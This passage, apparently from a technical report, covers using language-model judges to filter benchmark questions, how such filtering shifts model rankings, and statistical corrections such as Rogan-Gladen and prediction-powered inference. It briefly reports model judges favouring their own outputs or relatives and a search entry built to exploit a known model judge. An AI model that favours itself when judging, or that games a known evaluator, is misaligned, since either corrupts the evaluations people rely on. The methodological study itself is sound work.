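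Checking only the rejects would miss bad items that the filter kept. OpenTWBench also includes 255,854 questions from Taiwan's national examinations, which the team cleaned with written rules instead of a model. One rule removed 6,113 questions that referred to a missing figure. The team looked closely at the deleted questions and corrected several rules. For example, an early rule against English text had deleted 18,634 valid medical questions because they contained English terms.

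The team noticed only after the first release that many questions with missing figures had got through, because they described an image without using any of the words the rule searched for. A review of all 148 subjects removed another 2,180 questions, most of them for this reason. These were under 1% of the set, so they hardly affected the overall score, but the errors were concentrated in subjects that rely on images, with 277 in dentistry alone.

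The scores went mostly unused. Cho and Lee discarded the size of the scores because they considered models' confidence poorly calibrated across criteria. They had the model rank items on each criterion separately, then gave each item 1 divided by its rank and added these values across the criteria. On 100 Wikipedia passages, they measured how highly each method placed the sentences people had marked as evidence, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With GPT-5 Nano, combining ranks scored 0.463 and averaging the rescaled scores scored 0.391. With the stronger GPT-5, combining ranks scored 0.467 and averaging scored 0.424. Ranks cannot replace a threshold, however, because an item's place in a list does not show whether it belongs in the domain.

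Roytburg and Miller are the only team in the table that asked for a confidence in the verdict itself. They could test these confidence scores, because each of their 120 audited decisions has Gemini's confidence and two human verdicts. Comparing the confidence on the 7 to 11 disputed decisions with the confidence on the rest would give a first indication of whether people should review the low-confidence papers, but with so few disputed cases, the comparison could detect only a large difference.

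## Scores and rankings before and after filtering

Audits of kept and rejected items show which verdicts a filter got wrong. To measure how far those mistakes moved the scores, researchers score the same models on the whole pool and on the kept set. None of the studies below does this for a filter that judges only whether a question belongs to a domain, although other studies may. One tests a filter that judges questions for quality and difficulty. Most of the others test model-panel filters, which keep or drop a question according to how many models answer it correctly. These panel studies show how selection by models can bias a ranking, but their figures can't be used as estimates for a cybersecurity filter, because a relevance verdict doesn't depend on whether anyone answers the question correctly.

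### Did the filter remove bad questions or hard ones?

In *STaD* (2026), An, Kadhe and colleagues at IBM built a test that shows which step of a problem a model fails at. The open model GPT-OSS-120B split each question into steps and wrote easier versions of it, with the first step already solved, then the first two, and so on. The team kept a question only if GPT-OSS-120B answered every version correctly, in order to discard questions it had split up wrongly.

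To see whether this had skewed the benchmarks, the team scored one small model, Granite 3.3 8B, before and after filtering. Its accuracy rose by 2.3 points on date and time problems (ToT Arithmetic), 2.4 points on school mathematics (GSM8K) and 9.8 points on harder mathematics (Math-Hard). Subtracting the published counts gives its accuracy on the removed questions.

| | Accuracy on all questions | On kept questions | On removed questions |
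|---|---|---|---|
| ToT Arithmetic | 30.2% (558 of 1,850) | 32.5% (470 of 1,448) | 21.9% (88 of 402) |
| GSM8K | 88.9% (1,172 of 1,319) | 91.2% (1,073 of 1,176) | 69.2% (99 of 143) |
| Math-Hard | 36.6% (485 of 1,324) | 46.4% (359 of 773) | 22.9% (126 of 551) |

The gap between Granite's scores on kept and removed questions is nearly as wide on GSM8K (22 points) as on Math-Hard (24 points), though An and colleagues call the first two changes small and warn only about Math-Hard. The GSM8K score changed less because the filter removed 11% of the questions there, compared with 42% on Math-Hard. Both scores changed because the filter tended to keep questions Granite gets right, as described by the covariance identity in the section on benchmark scores.

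The paper gives two explanations for the rise. Its appendix suggests that the removed questions were mostly ambiguous or noisy, and its limitations section says that the kept Math-Hard questions "may skew easier". The filtering rule could have both effects. GPT-OSS-120B will almost never match a wrong answer key, so the rule removes nearly all questions that have one. It is also more likely to remove hard questions, because the model is more likely to get at least one version wrong.

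The counts allow a rough test of the first explanation. If the sound questions among those removed were as easy for Granite as the kept ones, and Granite failed every faulty question, about 35 GSM8K questions (3% of the set) would have to be faulty, which is believable. On Math-Hard, about 280 (21%) would have to be faulty, and more if Granite got some faulty questions "right". Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, cite an audit of ten well-known test sets that found wrong labels on 3.3% of items on average. They also checked 695 image questions that all 12 of their test models had failed, and found defects in only 27.8%. So the filter probably removed many sound but hard questions from Math-Hard.

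People could check this directly with little effort by reading the 551 removed questions, mixed with some kept ones so that they don't know which are which, and marking those with a wrong answer key or unclear wording. If Granite then scored near 46% on the removed questions that proved sound, the filter had removed noise, but if it still scored near 23%, the filter had removed hard questions. Because only one model was scored, the comparison can't show whether the filter changed a ranking.

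The mix of topics also changed. The team sorted the questions into 40 groups by meaning and compared each group's share before and after filtering. The correlation between the two sets of shares was 0.99 on ToT Arithmetic, 0.89 on GSM8K and 0.68 on Math-Hard.

### A verdict on quality and difficulty

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, used a filter closer to a prompted relevance judge. They collected about three million unanswered questions from the Stack Exchange websites and cut them to 33,916 with simple rules based on age, views and votes. They then used two OpenAI models. GPT-4o tried to answer each question, and o4-mini, a reasoning model, read the question and the attempt. o4-mini judged whether the question was well defined, answerable in principle and objective. It also estimated the chance that GPT-4o's answer was correct and the chance that an expert could solve the question.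 A question passed if all nine yes-or-no verdicts (three per criterion) were yes and the estimates averaged at most 40% for GPT-4o's answer being correct and at most 70% for an expert solving the question. This left 7,685 questions.

Filtering lowered the estimated correctness of GPT-4o's answers from 51.2% to 14.1% and estimated expert solvability from 77.8% to 32.2%. Nie and colleagues conclude that the remaining questions really are harder. But part of the drop comes from the selection itself, because the filter removed every question for which o4-mini's estimate was above 40%, and the averages after filtering use the same kind of estimate. Some of the remaining estimates will have been low by chance, so judging new answers to the same questions would give a higher average. The questions have no known answers, so nobody can check o4-mini's estimates against the truth.

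The same selection would put GPT-4o at a disadvantage if the team ranked it against other models, because the filter kept questions that GPT-4o in particular seemed to fail.

### Why a panel member's own vote cannot raise its score

Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, works out this disadvantage exactly for model-panel filters. MMLU-Pro, the pool in the cybersecurity example, came from such a filter. Its makers gave the questions of the older MMLU exam to eight models and removed every question that five or more answered correctly.

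Suppose model M sits on that panel. On most questions its vote makes no difference, because at least five or at most three of the other seven models are right. M's vote matters only when exactly four of them are right. The filter then removes the question if M is also right, since that makes five, and keeps it if M is wrong.

To put a size on this, compare the panel with one in which an outside model takes M's seat. Let n be the number of questions kept with M on the panel, e the number kept only with M, l the number kept only with the outsider, and a the share M gets right on the outsider's set. The amount M loses by voting is

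penalty = [e × a + l × (1 − a)] / n

Neither term can be negative, so the penalty is zero or more for any panel, threshold and set of questions. In an invented example, both panels keep the same 1,000 questions, and M gets 400 of them right. M's vote keeps another 30 questions, all of which M gets wrong, while the outsider's vote keeps another 20, all of which M gets right. M then scores 400/1,030, or 38.8%, on the set it helped to choose and 420/1,020, or 41.2%, on the other.

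The proof holds only if the answers used for voting are also the ones scored. The size of the penalty depends on the data, so Li drew random panels from archived results and compared a member's score when an outsider replaced it with its score when the outsider replaced another member. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, a member lost 4.07 points with 8 models on the panel and 0.39 with 96. On MMLU, under MMLU-Pro's rule, it lost 6.48 points with 8 models and 1.03 with 64. The penalty is smaller in larger panels because each vote is less likely to be decisive.

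Rerunning a panel member with a different prompt reduces the penalty but doesn't remove it. BigCodeBench has two versions of each task, one with detailed documentation and one with a short instruction. When panels of 8 models voted on the first version and Li scored the members on the second, the members still lost 1.24 points, about a third of what they lost when scored on the answers used for voting.

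Filtering also puts models related to the judges at a disadvantage. Li compared panels of eight in which four members came from one family of models with panels in which only one did. On the tasks that the first kind of panel kept, other models from that family, which had never voted, scored 0.66 points lower relative to similar models from other families. That effect is small, but the gaps between models in a top-ten ranking are often smaller.

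### The order of models on filtered benchmarks

Four of the eight models used to filter MMLU-Pro were Llama 2 models, so the benchmark is a natural place to look for such effects. Li matched its text against the original MMLU and found that 6,580 of the 14,042 original questions remained. Five of the eight filter models have archived results on the full MMLU. Their accuracy on the kept questions, relative to their overall accuracy, was 1.68 points lower than that of comparable models not used in the filtering. None of 53,130 groups of five drawn from those comparable models showed as large a loss. The loss was 5.36 points for Llama-2-13b and about one point each for Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, while Yi-6B gained about one point.

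The evidence is weaker on MMLU-Pro's own version of the questions, which have up to ten options. The estimate there was 1.57 points, but about one in seven comparison groups did at least as badly.

Li also counted the pairs of models whose order reversed when only the kept questions were scored. Some close pairs reverse by chance on a smaller test, so the last column gives the usual range of reversals for random subsets of the same size.

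| Kept set | How it was chosen | Pairs of models | Pairs in the opposite order | Random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | Scope rule | 276 | 4 | 1–9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Human review of validity | 276 | 2 | 0–6 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | Partly by model panel | 11,628 | 935 | 615–975 |
| MMLU questions kept in MMLU-Pro | Model panel, then human review | 2,775 | 261 | 16–39 |
| Same, both models at 30% or above | Model panel, then human review | 595 | 7 | 1–8 |

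On the MMLU questions, 261 pairs of models changed order, and luck would account for at most 39. Most of these pairs involve models scoring near chance. The 31 unrelated systems that got under 40% on the full exam scored between 24.2% and 27.3% on the kept questions, where guessing among four options gives 25%, so their order on that set is close to random. Among models that scored at least 30% on the kept questions, the number of changes was within the range for random subsets, but Li chose that cutoff after seeing the results.

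Two models can also swap places in the raw scores without the reversal being statistically significant. Li found no significant reversals among the filter models and the unrelated systems. When he added 79 models derived from the filter models, he found 36 significant reversals, and in every one the model that fell behind was derived from Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b.

Difficulty explains some of the changes, since the kept questions are harder than a random subset. But the kept set also changed the order of more pairs than subsets matched on subject, estimated difficulty and answer key did (113 of 1,191 pairs of unrelated systems, against 46 to 63). The matched subsets were still slightly easier, and the published data don't separate the questions the panel removed from those that people removed later, so the study isn't enough to establish that the panel caused the additional changes.

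Anyone who filters MMLU-Pro for cybersecurity questions starts from this pool. Even a perfect relevance judge would leave the earlier selection in place.

The first two rows of the table are closer to a domain filter. SWE-bench asks models to fix real software bugs. SWE-bench Lite keeps 300 of its 2,294 tasks, chosen by a rule about their scope, and SWE-bench Verified keeps 500 of 1,699 tasks that people had reviewed. Neither selection depended on whether models solve the tasks, and neither changed the ranking of models more than a random subset would. But the comparison covers only 24 systems, and no language model made the selections.

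### When the rejected questions could change the result

A team that hasn't scored the rejected questions can still work out how different they would have to be to overturn its ranking. If a filter wrongly rejects a share W of the relevant questions, then for any score averaged over questions

true gap = (1 − W) × gap on kept questions + W × gap on rejected questions

Suppose model B leads model A by 2 points on the relevant questions the filter keeps. If the filter's sensitivity is 0.90, then W, the share of relevant questions it wrongly rejects, is 0.10. A comes out ahead on all the relevant questions only if it leads by more than 18 points on the rejected ones. At a sensitivity of 0.50, any lead above 2 points is enough. The formula doesn't account for irrelevant questions that the filter keeps.

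Li could measure the excluded part in one case, a benchmark in which models predict missing links between word meanings in the WordNet dictionary. Its construction rule had left out 71,094 of 112,199 meanings. Restoring them as possible answers reversed the order of one of 15 pairs of models. DistMult led ConvE by 0.0057 AUC on the benchmark, but ConvE led by 0.0104 on the full set. AUC here is the chance of ranking the correct answer above another candidate. The reversal disappeared when Li reweighted the added meanings to be as common as the original ones, and did not appear under the benchmark's other usual measure. So even a filter that excludes most of a pool may leave nearly every comparison unchanged, though this can depend on the metric.

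### A ranking that hardly moved

MMGist offers the strongest evidence that filtering can be done without harming a ranking. Yuan and colleagues combined 23,250 questions from 18 tests of how well models understand images, then filtered the questions in three steps.

1. Five models tried to answer the questions without seeing the image. The team removed 9,465 questions on which their average accuracy was too high (above 50%, or 80% for yes-or-no questions).
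2. Twelve models answered the rest with the image, and the team removed 4,954 on which they averaged over 90%.
3. Rules picked out suspicious questions, such as those that every model failed. Five model judges voted on them, human experts checked the ones the judges called faulty, and the team removed 1,569.

The first two steps are model-panel filters and the third is a quality verdict. The published comparison covers all three together, so it can't isolate the effect of the verdict.

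After filtering, the average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points, from about 62 to 42. The rank correlation between the orders before and after was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. The top three models stayed the same, and 21 of the 27 moved by at most one place. The gap between the best five and the worst five grew from 26.9 to 32.3 points.

That correlation is less reassuring for models of similar quality. The 27 models range from small open ones to the best commercial ones, with scores from 24 to 65, so most pairs would keep their order after almost any filter. GPT-5 led Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by 0.4 points before filtering and trailed it by 4.3 afterwards, falling from fifth place to eighth. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 18th to 22nd.

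The five models that voted in the first step are also in the ranking, as are other models from their developers. Those five lost 20.8 points on average, and the other 22 lost 20.2. Haiku lost the most of any model, 28.0 points, but Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which also voted, rose by one place. These results show no clear sign of the penalty that Li found, although some of the other 22 may have voted in the second step, which would hide it.

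MMLU-Pro's filter changed the order of many more pairs than MMGist's, probably in part because it left the weaker models guessing, while MMGist's weakest models still differ from one another. MMGist also spread its votes over five companies. Its second step removes only questions that almost every model solves, which reveal little about which model is better.

Filtering changed what the benchmark measures. It kept 96.0% of the questions from one test of visual puzzles and 15.7% of those from a test of university-level knowledge. The average score fell from 72.9% to 40.3% on expert knowledge, but only from 31.1% to 22.5% on visual logic.

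### Selection that could favour the panel

Filtering with a panel of models can also raise the panel members' own scores. *JMedEthicBench* measures whether models refuse unethical medical requests in Japanese. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had five models write 3,350 such requests and five others (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and versions of DeepSeek and Qwen) respond to them. They kept the 1,935 requests that at least two of the responding models refused.

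This reverses MMLU-Pro's rule. A model's refusal can keep a request in the dataset that it handles well, and its failure to refuse can remove one that it handles badly. By the same algebra, its own vote could never lower its score on those same responses. The final test uses longer conversations and mostly different versions of the models, so the direction of any effect there is unknown.

Liu and colleagues tested whether filtering had raised the scores of the five model families used as filters. They compared 15 models from those families with three outsiders, Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2. On a safety scale from 1 to 10, the outsiders averaged 6.17. The Claude models averaged 8.81 and the GPT models 8.75, but the Qwen, Gemini and DeepSeek models averaged between 5.62 and 6.27. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that Claude and GPT models are safer, since a filter bias should have raised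 the scores of all five families.

The statistics are inconclusive. A test that treats each model as one observation found no significant difference (p = 0.30), but with only three outsiders it would miss all but a very large bias. A second method put the difference between the groups at 0.03 to 2.11 points, which just excludes zero. Liu and colleagues also note that Claude Sonnet 4, the only model that both filtered and took the test, scored below Claude Opus 4.1. Opus is the larger model and might be expected to score higher anyway. Liu and colleagues accept that they can't rule out a remaining effect.

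A leave-one-out test like OpenTWBench's would be more informative. The team already has every model's refusals, so it could drop one model family's vote at a time, reselect the requests and see whether that family's score falls.

### Judges that favour their own relatives

The same kind of bias arises in search evaluation when one language model ranks the documents and another judges whether they are relevant. Both estimate relevance, so the judge may share the ranker's mistakes and reward them. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, tested this on search collections from 2019 and 2020. Their model judges significantly favoured search systems that rank with a language model, a bias that researchers had mostly only suspected until then. The judges also had trouble distinguishing systems that differed by small but statistically significant amounts.

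A judge seems to favor a model more strongly the more closely the two are related. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) used re-rankers, models that reorder search results, as judges. These judges rated their own re-ranker highest, others in its family next and other families lowest.

Clarke and Dietz, who are critics of automated judging, designed the search entry described earlier to do well when a model is the judge. According to Balog and colleagues, it ranked 5th when a model judged the results and 28th when people did. This gap shows how far someone can exploit a known judge, not how much rankings usually shift when nobody is trying to.

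Some earlier studies found that model judges favour text written by a model, but a preliminary study by Balog and colleagues found no evidence of this. Such a bias would matter for benchmarks in which one model wrote the questions and another filtered them.

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) had models both write a test and grade it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of several languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three translated the texts into English, and the model that had written them ranked the translations. On average, each model ranked its own translations first. At most one model can be the best translator, so the rankings can't reflect translation quality alone.

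To find the source of the bias, the team had an independent program grade the translations instead. Each model still seemed to have an advantage on its own texts, but the bias was significantly larger when the models also did the grading. In these languages, each model tended to use a narrow set of phrases, which it translated better than the other models did. Choosing the most varied texts reduced this advantage.

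Xu and colleagues report that the bias nearly vanishes in languages the models know well, which holds for two of the three models. On English chat prompts, Gemini and Claude ranked themselves close to where the other models ranked them, but GPT-4.1 ranked itself 0.21 places too high, about the same as in Bemba (0.22). The three models also largely agreed when they ranked much weaker open models, although GPT-4.1 placed Qwen3-32B lower than the other two did.

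Liu and colleagues found no such advantage when they compared models on conversations written by their own family and by others. Gemini and Qwen models did about equally well on both, and Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on conversations written by a Claude model. Their results may differ because the writing model was trying to make the other model fail, and because the graders, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini, were not in the ranking.

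A filter that judges only relevance has fewer ways to favour a model than a judge that grades answers. The risk of favouritism grows when the same model writes the questions, filters them and is then ranked on them.

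## Checking and correcting a filter

The error rates in the earlier sections come from other filters, prompts and pools, so a team has to measure its own. It can have people relabel a random sample of the filter's decisions, called an audit sample. These labels also help estimate how many relevant items the pool contains, but they cannot correct the filter's verdicts on items that nobody has read.

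### Drawing an audit sample

In the invented pool of 10,000 questions, the filter kept 925, of which 450 were about cybersecurity, and rejected 9,075, of which 50 were. A real team would know only how many questions the filter kept and rejected, but it can estimate how many in each group were about cybersecurity in four steps.

1. Fix the domain definition, the prompt and the threshold, then run the filter on the whole pool. The labels that helped to choose the prompt should not also test it, because the winning prompt partly owes its score to luck on those labels.
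2. Draw one random sample from the kept set and another from the rejected set. A single random sample of 500 from the whole pool would contain only about 46 kept questions.
3. Shuffle the two samples together, remove the filter's verdicts, scores and reasons, and have two people label every question independently.
4. Weight each label by the inverse of the question's chance of entering the sample.

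Suppose the team samples 200 of the 925 kept questions and 300 of the 9,075 rejected ones. Each sampled kept question then stands for 925 / 200 = 4.625 kept questions, and each sampled rejected question stands for 9,075 / 300 = 30.25 rejected ones.

| | Sampled | Labelled relevant | Weight | Estimated relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept set | 200 | 97 | 4.625 | 448.6 |
| Rejected set | 300 | 2 | 30.25 | 60.5 |
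| Total | 500 | 99 | | 509.1 |

The estimated sensitivity is 448.6/509.1, or 88%, and the same calculation for irrelevant questions gives a specificity of 95%. The true values are 90% and 95%. Without the weights, the estimates would be badly wrong, with a sensitivity of 98% (97 of 99 relevant questions kept) and a specificity of 74% (298 of 401 irrelevant questions rejected).

The labellers must not see the verdicts, because people who check existing labels tend to accept them. Using two labellers matters most when relevant items are rare. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had two annotators, who saw no automated judgments, look for defects in 80 automatically generated test conversations with an ordering chatbot. The annotators agreed on 72 conversations, but one flagged 15 and the other 9. In seven of the eight disagreements, one annotator had missed a real defect.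 Someone reading 300 rejected questions alone could also miss one of the two relevant ones, which would raise the estimated sensitivity from 88% to 94%.

### What finding nothing would prove

A sample of 300 rejects contains 1.65 missed questions on average, so chance has a large effect on the result. If the sample contains two, the 95% confidence interval for the share of rejects that are missed questions is 0.08% to 2.4%, or 7 to 217 questions. The filter's sensitivity could then be anywhere from 67% to 98%.

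The team has about a 19% chance of finding no relevant questions at all, even though the filter missed 50. By the rule of three, if none of n sampled items is relevant, the true rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. With 300 rejects the limit is 1%, or about 90 missed questions. A sample with no relevant questions would therefore show that the filter's sensitivity is probably at least 83%, though the filter could still have missed some. To show with the same confidence that it had missed no more than 25, the team would have to read over 1,000 rejects without finding a relevant one.

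The team can estimate the number of missed questions more precisely by sampling more heavily from the rejects that are likely to be mistakes. Suppose 1,000 of the rejects mention a security term, and these contain 40 of the 50 missed questions. Sampling 150 of them and 150 of the other 8,075, instead of 300 at random, reduces the standard error of the estimate from about 38 to 27. Every reject must still have some chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for rejects that could never be sampled. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for this kind of estimate, in which the chance of human labelling can depend on both the item and the model's verdict, but leaves testing it to future work.

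### Estimating how many items are relevant

A team with error rates from a separate labelled test set may want to estimate how many relevant items a new pool contains. The share that the filter kept is a poor estimate. In the example it is 9.25%, while the true prevalence is 5%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, for medical screening tests, which make the same two kinds of error.

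With sensitivity s, specificity c and prevalence p, the filter keeps a share s of the relevant items and a share 1 − c of the irrelevant ones:

share kept = sp + (1 − c)(1 − p) = (s + c − 1)p + (1 − c)

Solving for p gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

p = (share kept + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

In the example this is (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425/0.85, or 5.0%, which is correct. If the team measured specificity as 0.93 instead of 0.95, it would get 0.0225/0.83, or 2.7%, about half the true share of security questions. A measured specificity of 0.90 would give a negative prevalence. Errors in sensitivity matter far less here. Measuring it as 0.80 instead of 0.90 would give 5.7%.

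An error of two points in specificity is ordinary, since an estimate from 300 irrelevant items has a standard error of about 1.3 points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) derives, for a related method, that the effects of equal small errors in sensitivity and in the false positive rate are in the ratio p to 1 − p, where p is the prevalence. At a prevalence of 5%, an error in the false positive rate therefore has 19 times the effect of an equal error in sensitivity.

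*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the Rogan-Gladen estimate to language models and adds a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in s and c. It also shows how to divide a fixed number of human labels between relevant and irrelevant items. The team first labels a small pilot set, for example ten items of each kind, to see which error is more common, and then divides the remaining labels accordingly. For the example filter, the rule gives about seven irrelevant items for each relevant one. With 300 labels, this split gives a 95% margin of about 3.1 points on the prevalence estimate, compared with 4.0 points for an equal split.

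If s and c come from a weighted audit of the same pool, the formula only returns the estimate the weighted labels already gave, here 5.1% (509 of 10,000). It is useful only when the error rates come from elsewhere.

The estimate of about 500 security questions in the pool also doesn't show the team which of the 925 kept questions to delete, which rejects to bring back, or how models score on the relevant questions. Scoring a model requires its answers to questions that people have labelled, and the relevant questions that the filter rejected have a large influence on the result. Suppose model A's true score on the domain is 60%, and it correctly answered 61 of the 97 relevant kept questions in the audit. Because each of the two relevant rejects in the audit stands for 30 questions, the model's estimated score would be 55% if it got both wrong and 67% if it got both right.

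### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method from 2023, combines a few human labels with many model labels without estimating sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the pool. The team measures by how much the filter overstates the share of relevant items in that sample, and subtracts this from the filter's figure for the whole pool:

estimate = share kept in pool − (share kept in sample − share relevant in sample)

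In a random sample of 300 questions, the filter would keep about 28 and people would call about 15 relevant, a difference of 4.3 percentage points. Subtracting that from the 9.25% of questions the filter keeps gives a corrected estimate of 4.9% relevant.

A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the filter's verdicts count, using a factor λ:

estimate = share relevant in sample + λ × (share kept in pool − share kept in sample)

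With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 the team ignores the filter and uses only the human labels. The team chooses the λ that makes the estimate least uncertain, which is about 0.47 in the example.

The table compares ways of using 300 human labels on the example pool. The margins come from the variance formulas of Lee, Chen and their colleagues, and from the standard formula for separate samples. They are rough because some depend on only one or two missed questions.

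| Use of 300 human labels | 95% margin around the true 5.0% |
|---|---|
| Random sample, Rogan-Gladen | ±3.0 points |
| Random sample, PPI | ±2.6 points |
| Random sample, human labels alone | ±2.5 points |
| Random sample, PPI++ | ±1.9 points |
| 120 kept and 180 rejected questions, weighted | ±1.3 points |

Rogan-Gladen does worse here than ignoring the filter. Lee and colleagues prove that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction can beat human labels alone only when both exceed about 85%. Even at 95%, it helps only when between 6% and 94% of the items are relevant, and most domain filters work on pools near or below the low end of that range. The weighted audit does best because it labels a much larger share of the kept set, where relevant and irrelevant questions are most evenly mixed.

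Chen and colleagues prove that when the items to label are chosen at random and the pool is large, PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. They also prove that, for yes-or-no verdicts, no method of this type can be more precise than PPI++ with the best λ. They tested this on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and human votes for a random tenth of the 414 to 494 comparisons with each rival.

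Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan-Gladen, which is most of the range from 0 to 1. Uncorrected verdicts were even worse, and in several cases their intervals never contained the true value. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human votes in each sample would alone give an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, slightly narrower than with PPI++, so these weak judges seem to have added nothing.

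Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on Chatbot Arena, where none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat one based on human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

Rogan-Gladen's one advantage is that it can still work when the labelled data and the pool have different prevalences, because it relies on the filter's error rates, which can stay the same when prevalence changes. PPI relies on the average gap between the filter's verdicts and the human labels, which changes with prevalence. Suppose a team takes its labels from a test set in which half the questions are relevant. The filter keeps 47.5% of that set, 2.5 points too few, so PPI would add 2.5 points to the 9.25% kept from the real pool and estimate a prevalence of 11.75%. Rogan-Gladen would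 still give 5.0%. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, where the share of positive cases in the labelled data ranged from 0.25 to 0.75 and the true share was 0.5, only Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased. A team that draws its labels at random from the pool avoids this problem and can use the more precise methods.

For teams with few labels, Shen and colleagues estimate prevalence, sensitivity and the false positive rate together, but restrict the last two to ranges that the labelled data make plausible. This adds a small bias but makes the estimate vary less. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, it reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. Grouping the items by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

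### Where the corrections fail

All of these corrections depend on the quality of the judge. The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by Youden's J, so a small J magnifies errors. For GPT-3.5 in the 2023 search data, J was 0.25, so a one-point error in its specificity would shift the estimated prevalence by almost three points. In simulations by Chen and colleagues with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.6, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. Fiedler explains that a poor judge affects PPI++ less because its λ falls towards zero as the judge gets worse, and at zero the estimate uses only the human labels.

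No formula can correct a judge that flags nothing. Zhang and colleagues studied an ordering chatbot with an automated gate meant to block bad conversations. In one batch of 100, the gate flagged none, but people confirmed 23 defects. When the flagged share is 0, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives zero or a negative number whatever the error rates are. The formula also fails for a judge that accepts everything, because such a judge has a J of 0 and the formula divides by J.

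In a larger set of 220 conversations, the underlying model noted suspected bugs in 125, but the gate never used these notes. It failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed or broke a fixed rule. The scoring sheet also had only three categories, so the model filed 113 of its 114 notes about order confirmations and shopping carts under "brand voice". A relevance filter can fail similarly if the parser misreads every "yes", or if the prompt has no category for a question that belongs to two subjects. Reading a few dozen raw replies would reveal either fault.

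Error rates that shift between pools are harder to notice. Suppose a team measures a specificity of 0.95 on a general exam pool, then runs the filter on programming questions, where its specificity is 0.88. If the true prevalence is still 5%, the filter keeps 15.9% of the pool, and correcting that figure with the old error rates gives an estimated prevalence of 12.8%.

Fiedler's earlier biology comparison shows how large the error can be. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B, but Mistral Large's raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used one set of error rates for both models increased that deficit to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval (5.9 to 23.7) just missed the true value.

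Checking whether the error rates differ doesn't always reveal when a shared correction will mislead. On mathematics questions, the difference in J between the two models was small enough to be due to chance. Their true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, and the interval for that gap excluded zero.

### Adding models or people

Requiring two models to agree works very well if their mistakes are independent. Suppose a second filter has the same error rates as the first, and the team keeps only questions that both accept. It would keep 405 relevant questions and about 24 irrelevant ones, raising precision from 49% to 94% but losing 45 more security questions. But if the second model accepts 60% of the irrelevant questions that the first accepted, 285 of them remain and precision is only 59%.

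Different models often make the same mistakes, as the comparison of models and legal experts suggested. Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, tested five models from four developers and concluded that the models apply a consistent but more lenient standard of relevance than people do.

Scientific peer review provides more indirect evidence. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature journals, some written by human reviewers and others by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The overlap between two AI reviewers' criticisms was 21%, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. This shows that the models notice similar things, but it doesn't measure how often they make the same mistake, because the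 figures include valid criticisms as well as mistaken ones.

Schnabel, Trippas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-stage Large Language Model Pipelines Can Outperform GPT-4o in Relevance Assessment*, had one model grade passages from the 2023 search collection and a second model regrade only those the first had not called irrelevant. With GPT-4o mini first and GPT-4o second, the yes-or-no kappa was 0.400, the same as for GPT-4o mini alone. With the order reversed, it was 0.462, compared with 0.453 for GPT-4o alone. Both are 2024 models from the same company, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

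The usual alternative is to have people check the uncertain verdicts, but this has to work better than the simpler plan of having them check every question the filter kept. The example filter makes 525 mistakes, and 475 of them are in the kept set, so reading all 925 kept questions would correct 90% of the mistakes by checking 9% of the pool. Reading 925 verdicts chosen at random would correct about 49. Confidence scores are most useful after the kept set has been read, for choosing which rejected questions to read.

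None of these studies measured how many relevance mistakes such routing would fix. The closest result comes from Shen and colleagues, who found that the judge's confidence helped decide where human labels were most useful, but they were estimating an overall rate, not correcting individual verdicts. A team can test routing on its own audit sample by checking whether the filter's mistakes cluster among its low-confidence verdicts. It should also keep labelling a random sample of high-confidence verdicts, or it will miss the filter's confident mistakes.

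### A verdict first and a grade afterwards

Schnabel and colleagues also split the task in two, using one prompt to judge whether a passage is relevant and a second to grade the relevant passages from 1 to 3. The table shows the results for the 2023 collection. Cost is in US dollars per million input tokens, and Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on the full four-grade scale.

| Set-up | Kappa, yes or no | Alpha, four grades | Cost |
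|---|---|---|---|
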